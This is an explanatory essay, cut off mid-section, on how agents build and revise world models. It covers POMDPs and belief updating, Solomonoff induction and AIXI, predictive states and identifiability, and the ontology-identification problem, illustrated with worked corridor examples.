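# How an agent reads its observations and actions as a world, and re-identifies that world as it learns more

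## From a stream of observations and actions to a world

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is commonly defined as anything that receives observations and produces actions, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a person. An agent learns about its surroundings only through its observations and affects them only through its actions. A robot receives grids of numbers from its camera and sends voltages to its motors, and neither comes labeled with objects or places. To fetch a cup from the kitchen, the robot has to interpret the numbers and voltages as a record of its interaction with a world that contains kitchens and cups. It may have to revise that interpretation when it discovers that the building has another floor.

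The idea that minds work this way predates artificial intelligence. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. The paper also reports that researchers now use "world model" for very different systems and do not agree on a definition, so the terms need defining first.

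### The parts of a world model

The *stream*, or history, is the sequence of actions the agent has taken and observations it has received. A *hidden state* is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. The agent never sees it directly. Two rules connect hidden states to the stream. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *bridge rule* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) call it the observation function. Hidden states, a transition rule and a bridge rule together make a *world model*.

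An agent that has yet to find its model needs a set of candidate worlds to search, called its *world class*, such as all corridors of up to a hundred cells or every universe that a computer could simulate. An *interpretation* is one world from the class, together with the rules that connect the world's states to the agent's observations and the world's changes to the agent's actions. A model's *ontology* is the kinds of states and objects it uses to describe the world. Models of a four-cell corridor and a forty-cell corridor share an ontology (cells in a row), while a model that describes the same building as walls, doors and air has a different one.

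The wiki entry *World model* describes the usual process in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The agent starts with a class of possible worlds, receives observations and does something similar to Bayesian updating so that it can predict the outcomes of actions it might take.

For example, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither". The agent's goal is to stand at the right end.

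If we number the cells 1 to 4 from the left, the hidden state is the number of the agent's cell. The transition rule is the rule about moves and walls. Under the bridge rule, cell 1 produces "left end", cell 4 produces "right end", and cells 2 and 3 produce "neither". A stream in this world might be "neither", right, "neither", right, "right end". The cells are part of the interpretation and don't appear in the stream.

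De Blanc writes such a model as a handful of matrices. A model with *n* states needs one *n*-by-*n* transition matrix for each action, plus an output matrix with a row for each sensor report and a column for each state. The corridor therefore takes two four-by-four matrices and one three-by-four matrix. In the matrix for "right", column 2 has its single 1 in row 3, because a move right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, and column 4 has its 1 in row 4, because of the wall. The set of actions and the set of sensor reports stay fixed as features of the agent's body, whatever model the agent adopts. (De Blanc uses "ontology" as another word for the whole model, a wider sense than the one above.)

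### The POMDP and the belief state

The corridor is a simple case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought POMDPs from operations research to the attention of AI researchers. They define a POMDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T*, a reward function *R*, a set of observations, and an observation function *O*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees an observation instead of the state. Their observation function may depend on the action as well as the state it leads to, whereas de Blanc's depends on the state alone. Their reward function scores each action in each state, and serves the same purpose as de Blanc's utility function over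 states.

The POMDP remains the standard form. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) find in their survey *World Models* that most modern world models operate within it, though a learned model always approximates the transition function and only sometimes the other two. The Shanghai team criticises loose usage but also takes the POMDP as the natural formalisation.

When an agent cannot see the state, Kaelbling and colleagues have it keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states of one world model, given the stream so far. Reacting only to the latest observation is a poor policy, because the agent would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Keeping only a best guess is not much better. In their example, an office robot is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The robot may do well to go and read a sign, but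 it can work this out only if it keeps track of how unsure it is.

Write *b(s)* for the probability that the agent assigns to state *s*. After it takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives its new probability for each state *s′*:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The calculation has two steps, prediction and correction. The sum gives the prediction by carrying the old probabilities forward through the transition rule, without using the new observation. Multiplying by *O* corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states that were more likely to produce the observation. Dividing by the denominator, which is the probability the agent had given this observation beforehand, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

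Suppose the agent doesn't know where it is in the corridor, so its belief is one quarter for each cell. It gets its first reading before it moves, so only the correction step applies; *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) defines that step as a separate operator. The reading is "neither". Only cells 2 and 3 produce this reading, and they always do, so the belief becomes one half on each. The agent then moves right, either from cell 2 to cell 3 or from cell 3 to cell 4. The sensor reads "neither" again, which rules out cell 4.

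| Stage | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the reading "neither" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After a move right, before the next reading | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After a second "neither" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent is now certain that it is in cell 3, although both of its readings were the uninformative one. It could have started in either of two cells that look alike, but the move would have taken it from them to two cells that look different. If the sensor had reported "right end" after the move, the agent would have been equally certain that it was in cell 4.

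The agent can become certain this easily only because de Blanc's corridor has no noise. Kaelbling and colleagues work through another row of four cells, in which the third cell is the goal, the other three look identical, and every move has a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the identical cells. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067 for cell 1, 0.3 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for cell 4. Removing the goal and rescaling leaves 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, these become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. Most of the probability shifts to cell 4, but never all of it, because a run of failed moves could always explain what the agent has seen.

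Kaelbling and colleagues also note that a properly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the stream. Once the agent has it, the agent would learn nothing more about the present state from further details of its past actions and observations, so it doesn't need to keep a record of them. But this is guaranteed only if the agent's model is correct. If the agent kept only its belief about four cells and the corridor turned out not to have four, it would want the record it had discarded.

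Planning is much harder than keeping track. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports two known results. Finding an optimal plan over belief states for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. For an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm solves every case. Practical planners therefore approximate the optimal plan.

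### Three separate questions

Suppose the agent, certain that it is in cell 3, moves right once more and the sensor again reports "neither". The four-cell model gave that report a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides by zero and the update is undefined. Redistributing probability among the four cells will not help, because the model itself is wrong. A five-cell corridor is consistent with the same stream.

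An agent uses the belief update to work out where it is in its model. The update requires the states, the transition rule and the bridge rule to be given in advance. Kaelbling and colleagues say explicitly that they address planning for an agent that already has a complete and correct model of how the world behaves.

The question "Which model is right?" is about the three components that belief filtering needs: an initial distribution, a transition model and an observation model. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) points out that the agent must learn these from experience when nobody supplies them.

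An agent that changes models must also work out what the old model's terms mean in the new one. The corridor agent wants to stand at the right end, and its programmer may have written that goal as "utility 1 in cell 4, utility 0 elsewhere". If the new model has five cells, the fourth cell from the left is no longer the end. De Blanc's larger example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at some temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, so the goal may refer to nothing in the model. Better data about which physics is true would not settle what the agent ought to want under it. De Blanc proposes a method for translating goals between models, but calls it ad hoc.

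The line between uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the model is arguably artificial, and de Blanc suggests that one might want to erase it. This is easy to do by letting the hidden state be a pair, a model and a state within that model, and running a single belief update over all the pairs. The method works well for prediction, but it covers only the models that somebody listed beforehand. It also does not solve the problem of goals, since a utility function written for the states of one model assigns no value to the states of the others. De Blanc accepts this second point and recasts it as a problem of generalisation, in which the agent has utilities for some of the states in one big model and needs to extend them to the rest.

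### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out the case where the list of models includes everything a computer could produce, first for an agent that only watches and predicts. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains this case. The environment sends the agent one bit per turn, and the candidate environments are all Turing machines, meaning all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits needed to write the program for some fixed universal computer, so every extra bit halves the weight. Longer programs get less weight partly because there are 2^N strings of N bits, so as N grows, the weight must be divided among more of them.

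*Solomonoff induction* then discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits received so far, and predicts the next bit from the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights. Suppose the agent has seen 0101… for a hundred bits and only two programs remain. One, 20 bits long, prints 01 forever. The other, 30 bits long, prints 01 fifty times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the agent expects a 0 next with probability 1,024/1,025. If a 1 arrives instead, the agent discards the shorter program. Solomonoff proved that for any computable probability distribution that generates the bits, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

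AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. Its candidate programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations and a numerical reward. AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce its whole stream so far and weights each by 2^(−length). For each possible plan, it then calculates the weighted average of the total reward the plan would earn under these programs up to a fixed final step (Hutter 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). A plan can make later actions depend on later observations. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and repeats the calculation. The same method covers noisy worlds, because Hutter can treat them as mixtures of deterministic programs.

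AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It is impossible to build because no computer can carry out the calculation, and the general-purpose approximations that provably improve with more computing power remain impractical. By the time of Hutter's survey, a more modest approximation had learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker from scratch, without being given the rules.

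AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so no environment in its world class contains AIXI. Soares describes AIXI as sealed off from the world except for two slits, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) enlarges the class so that it can include worlds that contain other such agents.

Later arguments use AIXI as the agent with unlimited computing power, so it matters what kind of interpretation it ends up with. A POMDP specifies its states, transition rule and bridge rule separately, but AIXI's programs only have to produce the right readings. In the corridor, some of the surviving programs would keep a counter that runs from 1 to 4, while many others would produce the same readings without any part that we could identify as a cell. As Hutter writes, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs."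 This isn't a problem for AIXI itself, because its goal is a number in its own input, which stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. But if the reward is replaced with a goal about the world, someone has to find what the goal refers to inside the agent's programs. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* considers an AIXI-like agent that should make diamonds, and argues that there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program that successfully predicts the agent's readings.

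## What the stream can and cannot reveal about the world behind it

Any stream is compatible with many worlds, so every agent, not just AIXI, has many ways to explain the same readings. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out how much those worlds can differ. The practical motivation is testing AI systems in simulations. To see how a robot behaves, a tester only needs to simulate a world that the robot could not tell from the real one, not the quantum physics of the whole planet. The title alludes to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which gets all its sensations from a computer and may have no way of finding out.

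### One interface, many worlds

An agent's *interface* is the set of probabilities of each observation sequence given each action sequence. It doesn't include what produces the observations. Suppose an agent in the four-cell corridor is equally likely to start in any cell, and on each turn it moves and then reads the cell it reaches. One entry in its interface is a probability of 1/4 that two moves right both give "neither", because this happens only if the agent started in cell 1.

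Rosas and colleagues use *transducers* to describe the mechanisms that could produce an interface. A transducer is a machine that keeps an internal state and turns actions into observations. It has a set of states, a starting probability for each, and a rule that gives the joint probability of each observation and next state, given the current state and action. A POMDP is a special case in which observing the world does not change it. Transducers also cover states that change with each observation, such as an agent's belief state. Rosas and colleagues therefore count both the corridor and the agent's beliefs about the corridor as world models.

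Every interface has at least one transducer, provided that later actions cannot change earlier observations. We can build one by using the whole stream so far as its state. After each turn, the model adds the latest action and observation to the record. It finds the probability of the next observation by dividing the probability of the record with the next action and observation added by the probability of the record so far. For example, a move right gives "neither" with probability 1/2, and two moves right give "neither" twice with probability 1/4. So after one move right and one "neither", another move right gives "neither" with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. This model contains no cells or walls, but its predictions exactly match the corridor's. It is also very wasteful, because the record grows with every turn. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the character in a Borges story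 who cannot forget anything.

Two models of the same interface can differ on when an outcome was settled. Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin repeatedly and will see either all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2. In one possible world, the tosser picked either a double-headed or a double-tailed coin beforehand. In another, the first toss is fair and a hidden mechanism makes every later toss repeat it. The first world has two states, one for each coin. The second has three: not yet tossed, stuck on heads and stuck on tails. The agent cannot learn from any observation whether the outcome was settled before the first toss.

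### Merging states that behave alike

If many models generate the same interface, we might hope to pick the simplest. The standard way to simplify a model is *bisimulation*, which merges states that behave the same way. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same observations and lead to bisimilar successors under every action. If the model involves chance, the probabilities must match too.

Suppose the corridor is also either red or blue, but the sensor cannot detect the colour and the colour does not affect the agent's moves. The model now has eight states, from 1-red to 4-blue. We first group the states by reading. The two versions of cell 1 give "left end", the two versions of cell 4 give "right end", and the four versions of cells 2 and 3 give "neither".

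Next we check where each state leads. A move left takes 2-red and 2-blue into the "left end" group, but it takes 3-red and 3-blue to another state in the "neither" group. So we split the "neither" group into one group for cell 2 and one for cell 3. When we check again, the red and blue versions of each cell lead to the same group under both moves, so we stop splitting, and the eight states have become four.

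Rosas and colleagues prove that merging bisimilar states never changes the interface. So the agent could not learn from any stream whether its corridor is red or blue, or whether the corridor has a colour at all. If the agent's goal were to stand on a red floor, it could never find out whether it had succeeded.

### Why merging can miss the smallest model

Bisimulation reduces the coloured corridor as far as possible, but it cannot reduce the three-state coin. Each of the three states gives different predictions, so no two of them are bisimilar. Yet the world with a coin picked beforehand has only two states and generates the same interface.

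Bisimulation can miss states that the model doesn't need. A table can describe the model with one row for each state and one column for each combination of actions and observations. Each entry is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions from that state. Bisimulation merges only states whose rows are equal. In the coin example, the row for "not yet tossed" is the average of the other two rows and equals neither, so bisimulation keeps that state. But the model can drop it and start in each of the other two states with probability 1/2.

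The *canonical dimension* of a transducer is the number of linearly independent rows in this table, which means the number left after we remove every row that is a weighted sum of others. If it equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same interface. The three-state coin has canonical dimension two. The corridor has four, which we can check with four short experiments:

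- Only from cell 1 do two moves right give "neither", "neither".
- Only from cell 2 do two moves right give "neither", "right end".
- Only from cell 3 do two moves left give "neither", "left end".
- Only from cell 4 do two moves left give "neither", "neither".

Each cell's row has a 1 where the other three have a 0, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and the corridor needs at least four states.

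Sometimes the weights have to be negative. Suppose a machine holds a card with two digits, each 0 or 1, and on each turn the agent presses one of two buttons. The first button shows the first digit and the second button shows the second digit. The machine then discards the card, draws a new one at random and shows it to the agent. The four possible cards are the four states, and no two are bisimilar, because any two cards differ in at least one digit, which one of the buttons would show. But the row for card 11 equals the row for 01 plus the row for 10 minus the row for 00. For the probability that the first button shows a 1, this gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the other columns work out in the same way. The canonical dimension is therefore three.

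No ordinary three-state transducer can generate this interface, because the agent is certain of four different pairs of answers at different times, and each pair needs its own state. A *generalised transducer*, which allows negative "probabilities" for its states, can generate it with three. It represents card 11 as 01 plus 10 minus 00, and its predictions about the digits are still proper probabilities.

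Rosas and colleagues show that a standard matrix technique can always reduce a finite model to its canonical dimension if negative numbers are allowed. For ordinary transducers, they know of no general algorithm that builds a model of that size, even where one exists. A model with negative numbers can still be used to calculate predictions, but nobody can run it from one state to the next as a simulated history, because a state can't occur with probability minus one. The model therefore doesn't describe a world that the agent might be in.

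### Predictive states

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, take a different approach. They start from the agent's histories instead of from a guess about the world. Two histories *h* and *h′* belong together if they give the same probabilities for every future, whatever the agent goes on to do:

Pr(o₁ … o_L | h, a₁ … a_L) = Pr(o₁ … o_L | h′, a₁ … a_L)

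for every length *L*, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. Each group of histories is one *predictive state*, and the transducer that has these groups as its states is the *ε-transducer* (epsilon-transducer).

For the corridor with an unknown starting cell, this gives six predictive states. Before its first move, the agent is in the state "unknown start". If its first reading is "neither", it could be in cell 2 or cell 3. After every other history, the agent knows exactly where it is, which adds one predictive state for each cell.

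| Predictive state | After a move left | After a move right |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown start | "left end": cell 1; "neither": 2 or 3 | "right end": cell 4; "neither": 2 or 3 |
| 2 or 3 | "left end": cell 1; "neither": cell 2 | "right end": cell 4; "neither": cell 3 |
| Cell 1 | "left end": cell 1 | "neither": cell 2 |
| Cell 2 | "left end": cell 1 | "neither": cell 3 |
| Cell 3 | "neither": cell 2 | "right end": cell 4 |
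| Cell 4 | "neither": cell 3 | "right end": cell 4 |

The first two rows show why the definition has to cover futures of every length. From either state, a single move gives an end reading or "neither" with equal probability, so the predictions for one move are the same. The predictions for two moves differ, because moving right twice gives "neither" both times with probability 1/4 from the unknown start, but never from "2 or 3".

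The ε-transducer is larger than the corridor here because it has to represent the agent's ignorance as well as its position. The agent leaves the two extra states after at most two moves and never returns to them. Barnett and Crutchfield mostly set such temporary states aside by considering infinitely long pasts, which would leave only the four cells.

In other cases the ε-transducer is much smaller than the physical world. Rosas and colleagues imagine a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the back, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They suggest that it needs only about 13² states, to count the red and black cards since the last shuffle, although the deck has 13! possible orders, about 6.2 billion. This seems too few, because without a shuffle the colours repeat in the same order after 13 cards, and a robot that remembers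 the order can predict them. But even remembering the full sequence of colours since the last shuffle, up to 13 cards, takes at most 16,383 states.

A world model is *predictive* if its state holds no information about future observations beyond what the stream already contains. The complete record of the stream and belief states are both predictive. The cells of the corridor are not, because the agent's true cell determines readings that the agent cannot yet predict. The world with a coin picked beforehand is not predictive either. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the bisimilar states of any predictive world model yields the ε-transducer, apart from the names of the states. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest predictive model of its interface.

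The proof extends a lemma of Barnett and Crutchfield. Suppose a rival model used one state for two histories that require different forecasts. Its forecast from that state could only be a blend of the two, which is more uncertain than the original forecasts are on average, so its predictions would be worse than those based on the full history. A model that predicts as well as the full history may therefore split a predictive state into several, but it cannot put histories from different predictive states into the same state.

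So agents with different pictures of the world can agree on everything they could test. Suppose one agent believes the corridor is plain and another believes it is coloured. The second agent may hold beliefs such as "cell 3, and red with probability 0.3". Once we merge the beliefs that lead to the same predictions, both agents have the same six states.

There can also be infinitely many predictive states, even when the world is small. Suppose an agent in the noisy row of four cells from Kaelbling and colleagues keeps moving east without seeing the goal. The probability that its next move reaches the goal is 0.33 at first, then 0.45, 0.22, 0.19, 0.13 and so on towards 0.1. Each forecast is different, so each belongs to a different predictive state. Barnett and Crutchfield analyse another case, in which the state of a small hidden model carries 1 bit of information while its infinitely many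 predictive states carry about 2.71 bits. An agent in such a world could not store its exact predictive state in a finite list, but it could still calculate with a belief over the hidden states.

### Describing the state by the results of tests

*Predictive state representations* also describe a system's state through its future observations. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, start from a table with one row for each history and one column for each *test*, a sequence of actions together with the observations that count as success. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. The ε-transducer has one state for each distinct row, whereas Singh and colleagues count the linearly independent rows and call this number the system's *linear dimension*.

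The corridor has six different rows but a linear dimension of four, because the row for the unknown start is the average of the rows for the four cells, and the row for "2 or 3" is the average of two of them. An agent therefore needs to keep only four numbers, the success probabilities of four *core tests*, and the four two-move experiments above can serve as those tests. Every other prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the agent can update them after each turn without any notion of a cell. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) makes the general point that someone who knows the expected results of all possible tests knows everything there is to know about the state.

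Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP with *k* states has a linear dimension of at most *k*. The converse is false, and they cite a counterexample by Herbert Jaeger, a system that has a linear dimension of three but that no model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can generate. So an interface can have a short description in terms of tests even when no world with finitely many such states could produce it. The weights in that description can be negative, as in a generalised transducer.

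Rosas and colleagues treat predictive state representations, Vanessa Kosoy's *instrumental states* (2019) and the grouping of histories as the same construction. All three do group histories the same way, but Singh and colleagues add a more compact way of storing the grouping.

### When the hidden states are identifiable

A feature of a model is *identifiable* if the available data determine it, possibly up to a harmless change. Renaming hidden states is always harmless, because names like "cell 1" never appear in the stream.

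If the agent knows the corridor's whole interface and knows that its world has exactly four states, it can identify the cells up to renaming. Depending on its history, the agent can be certain of any one of four incompatible forecasts. Each forecast requires at least one state of its own, so with four states, each corresponds to exactly one. If the agent doesn't know the number of states, it can't rule out the coloured corridor, which fits the same data.

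For an agent that only watches, the transducer becomes a *hidden Markov model*, a world model without actions. Barnett and Crutchfield give three conditions under which the probabilities of the observations determine such a model, up to renaming its states, among all models that meet the same conditions. Every state must be reachable from every other, no two states may give the same predictions, and the current state and observation must together determine the next state, a property they call *unifilarity*.

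Unifilarity is a demanding condition, and without it there can be a continuum of different models of the same size. Write *T(o)* for the matrix that contains the probabilities of giving observation *o* while moving from each state to each other state, and *p* for the column of starting probabilities. The probability of a sequence of observations is then

Pr(o₁ … o_n) = 1ᵀ · T(o_n) ⋯ T(o₁) · p

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones that adds up the results. Now take any invertible matrix *C* whose columns each add up to one. If we replace every *T(o)* with *C·T(o)·C⁻¹* and *p* with *C·p*, the copies of *C* and *C⁻¹* cancel and every prediction stays the same. Renaming the states is the special case in which *C* only shuffles them. But if all the numbers in the original model are above zero, we can also choose a *C* that blends the states very slightly, and the numbers will stay above zero. The result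 is another legitimate hidden Markov model with the same observable behaviour.

Fewer choices of *C* work when each state has its own fixed observation probabilities, as in the corridor, because *C* must then preserve that arrangement too. Still, there is no complete general method. Rosas and colleagues note that even reducing a hidden Markov model to its smallest form is not a fully solved problem. Neural networks that learn latent variables face a similar problem.

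### What the agent never tries

All of these results assume that the whole interface is known, but a real agent has a single stream, which records the outcome of only one sequence of actions.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 and only moves left, into the wall. It reads "left end" every time, whether the corridor has four cells or four thousand. This stream has probability one in both corridors, so watching for longer or reasoning better will not help the agent tell them apart. If it walks to cell 3 and reads "neither", it learns that there is at least one more cell, but it has to walk to the far end to learn how many.

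Barnett and Crutchfield describe a two-state channel as an example. If every input is a 1, the channel stays in one state permanently and appears to have no memory. If the inputs are fair coin flips, it spends half its time in each state. They therefore require the inputs to meet certain conditions in order to recover a transducer from data.

Trying every action is not always enough either, because some events happen only once. The agent that watches the repeating coin may see heads forever, and it could not then learn from its stream that its interface gives tails a probability of 1/2. Barnett and Crutchfield mostly avoid this problem by studying *ergodic* processes, in which almost any single long run gives good estimates of all the probabilities. An agent that cannot restart its world has to assume that its world is ergodic.

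The data therefore determine at most the interface, and an agent that has left some actions untried will know less than that. Any further claim about the world needs another source, whether it concerns the colour of the corridor, when the coin's outcome was settled, or where the line falls between the world and the senses. For example, a mirror-image corridor with crossed wires to the motors and from the sensor would produce exactly the same stream. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that a model built from measurements describes the system and the sensor together, and they leave open whether there is a natural way to separate the two.

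The further source might be a preference for simpler worlds, the designers' knowledge of how they built the sensor, or a restriction on the class of worlds the agent considers. For example, an agent that considers only plain corridors can work out the corridor's length by walking from one end to the other. The walk may show that no plain corridor fits the stream, but it can never confirm that this restriction was right.

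## Choosing the class of worlds, and what happens when the true world is not in it

Designers choose an agent's world class before the agent has seen anything, and the agent can never come to believe in a world they left out. They therefore want a broad class, but they also want to be able to look inside the worlds in it, and it is hard to get both. They want to look inside because, as Soares points out, anyone who judges an agent by its goals must be able to find the things those goals mention in any world in the class.

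### Three classes of worlds

The class of all programs, which AIXI uses, contains an explanation for every stream that a computer could generate. It may also contain our universe. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision, though he adds that the world once looked Newtonian.

Nobody can read the programs in this class, which was also the problem with the diamond-making agent earlier. *Ontology identification problem*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an extreme example. One successful program might simulate a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and starts predicting the agent's next bits. To count the diamonds around the agent, we would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, read its thoughts and hope that it had already counted the diamonds.

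Designers can instead fix the laws of physics and let only the contents of the universe vary. Yudkowsky imagines a model in which the number 6 stands for a carbon atom and a list of bonded neighbours follows each atom. A carbon atom inside a diamond is a 6 followed by a list of exactly four 6s. A short program can count these atoms in any universe the agent considers, but the agent can consider only universes that obey the chosen laws.

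Structured causal models lie in between. A *dynamic Bayesian network* describes the world as a set of variables at each time step, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities given the values of its causes. In the corridor, arrows would run from the agent's position and action to its next position, and from its position to the sensor reading. Yudkowsky believes, though he has no citation, that such networks can represent any program with bounded memory. Their arrows also let a designer ask what caused a particular picture of a diamond, which nobody knows how to ask of an arbitrary program.

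### The atoms-only AIXI

Yudkowsky considers a case where the fixed physics is wrong. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build a version of AIXI to make as much diamond as possible. He calls it AIXI-atomic, and its class of worlds contains only simulated universes of classical atoms.

He sets two difficulties aside. Classical physics fails even for familiar things, since it predicts that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths. He therefore assumes that the programmers have patched the laws to reproduce everything observed so far. A description of a universe's atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what it sees, so he assumes that each universe contains a single hypercomputer, on which the agent runs, and that the agent knows a fixed bridge rule that maps simulated light on its webcam to webcam data.

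AIXI-atomic learns and plans as AIXI does, but it counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in each universe's future instead of adding up rewards.

Now someone runs AIXI-atomic in our universe, with one hypercomputer added, and it sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude, as a physicist would, that atoms have parts, because nothing in its class is smaller than an atom. But a universe of atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest explanation in the class is therefore a giant atomic computer that runs such a simulation and controls what the webcam sees.

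More experiments will not lead the agent to abandon this explanation, because the giant computer and the quantum universe would give it the same observations in response to the same actions. The mistake matters because AIXI-atomic tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe around the giant computer and counts none of ours. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

He points out that the fault could also lie in the agent's goal. Suppose an agent believes in quarks, but its utility is the same constant in every universe made of them. When it compares two actions, those universes contribute equally to both and cancel out. Its choices then depend only on universes with indivisible carbon atoms, to which it still gives a tiny probability, so it behaves exactly like AIXI-atomic. We would want it to decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons,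 but that requires a way of moving a goal from one model to another.

Adding quantum physics to the class would fix this case. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them.

### Priors that are general but readable

Yudkowsky proposes a *transparent prior* as a remedy. The agent would have an explanation for every computable stream, but not every program would count as an explanation. He uses dynamic Bayesian networks as a deliberately unrealistic example. He hopes for a richer causal language, with objects and categories, in which the simplest successful model of our world would already contain a category for diamond. The designers would know how to read the list of categories, so they could look for the one whose members cause pictures of diamonds, or whose members each bond to four similar things.

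His own objection is that a network may have no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating another program that does. The readable variables would then describe the parts of a computer, as the atoms do in AIXI-atomic's explanation.

Under simplicity weights, whether this happens depends on which description is shorter. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's world takes 10,000 bits, and a network needs another 1,000 bits to describe a machine that can run it. The simulation then takes 11,000 bits. If a direct causal description of the world takes 10,500 bits, it gets 2^500 times the weight of the simulation. If it takes 11,500 bits, the simulation gets 2^500 times the weight of the direct description, and the agent ends up with an unreadable world from a readable class. The class includes the simulation because it is fully general. The designers can only hope that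 their language suits the world well enough for the direct description to be shorter.

A critical comment under the Arbital article argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter considers that approach a dead end anyway. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same method to find programmers again under a new physics. Learning from perceptions might even work for AIXI-atomic. If it learned "diamond" as whatever causes certain pictures, the word could refer to patterns inside the giant computer that correspond to our diamonds. But the word could also refer to something outside the computer, and the commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

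### A missing cell that looks like a slip

The same failure can happen in a corridor. Suppose an agent considers only four-cell corridors in which every move has the same unknown probability *p* of slipping and leaving the agent where it was. The real corridor has five cells, and moves never slip. The agent starts at the left end and moves right four times, reading "neither", "neither", "neither", "right end".

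Crossing four cells takes three successful moves, so the agent has to conclude that one of its four moves slipped. It can't have been the first, because the sensor would have reported "left end" again. It can't have been the fourth, because that move reached the right end. The second or the third must have slipped, and each possibility has probability p(1−p)³. The likelihood of the readings is therefore 2p(1−p)³. It peaks at p = 1/4, where its slope, 2(1−p)²(1−4p), is zero.

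The agent then walks back, and again needs four moves. If every slip rate was equally likely at first, its beliefs develop as follows:

| Crossings | Average estimate of *p* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.007 |

The agent becomes almost certain that it slips a quarter of the time, although it has never slipped. With p = 1/4, it expects about 42% of crossings to take only three moves and a quarter of its first moves to fail, but neither ever happens. It still settles on this slip rate because Bayes' rule only compares the members of the class with each other, and no other slip rate fits its observations better.

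The true world, a five-cell corridor, has a prior probability of zero, so no number of crossings can raise its probability. It gives each crossing a probability of 1, against 0.211 for the best four-cell corridor, so with any nonzero prior, each crossing would multiply the odds in favour of the five-cell corridor by at least 4.7. Even starting from one in a million, it would overtake all the four-cell corridors together within nine crossings.

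### Settling on the closest model

The slip rate of 1/4 is an example of a general result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, an agent with a misspecified class ends up confining its beliefs to a particular set of models. These are the models closest to the truth by a measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *P* gives the true probabilities of the observations *y* and *Q* gives the model's, it is

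D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

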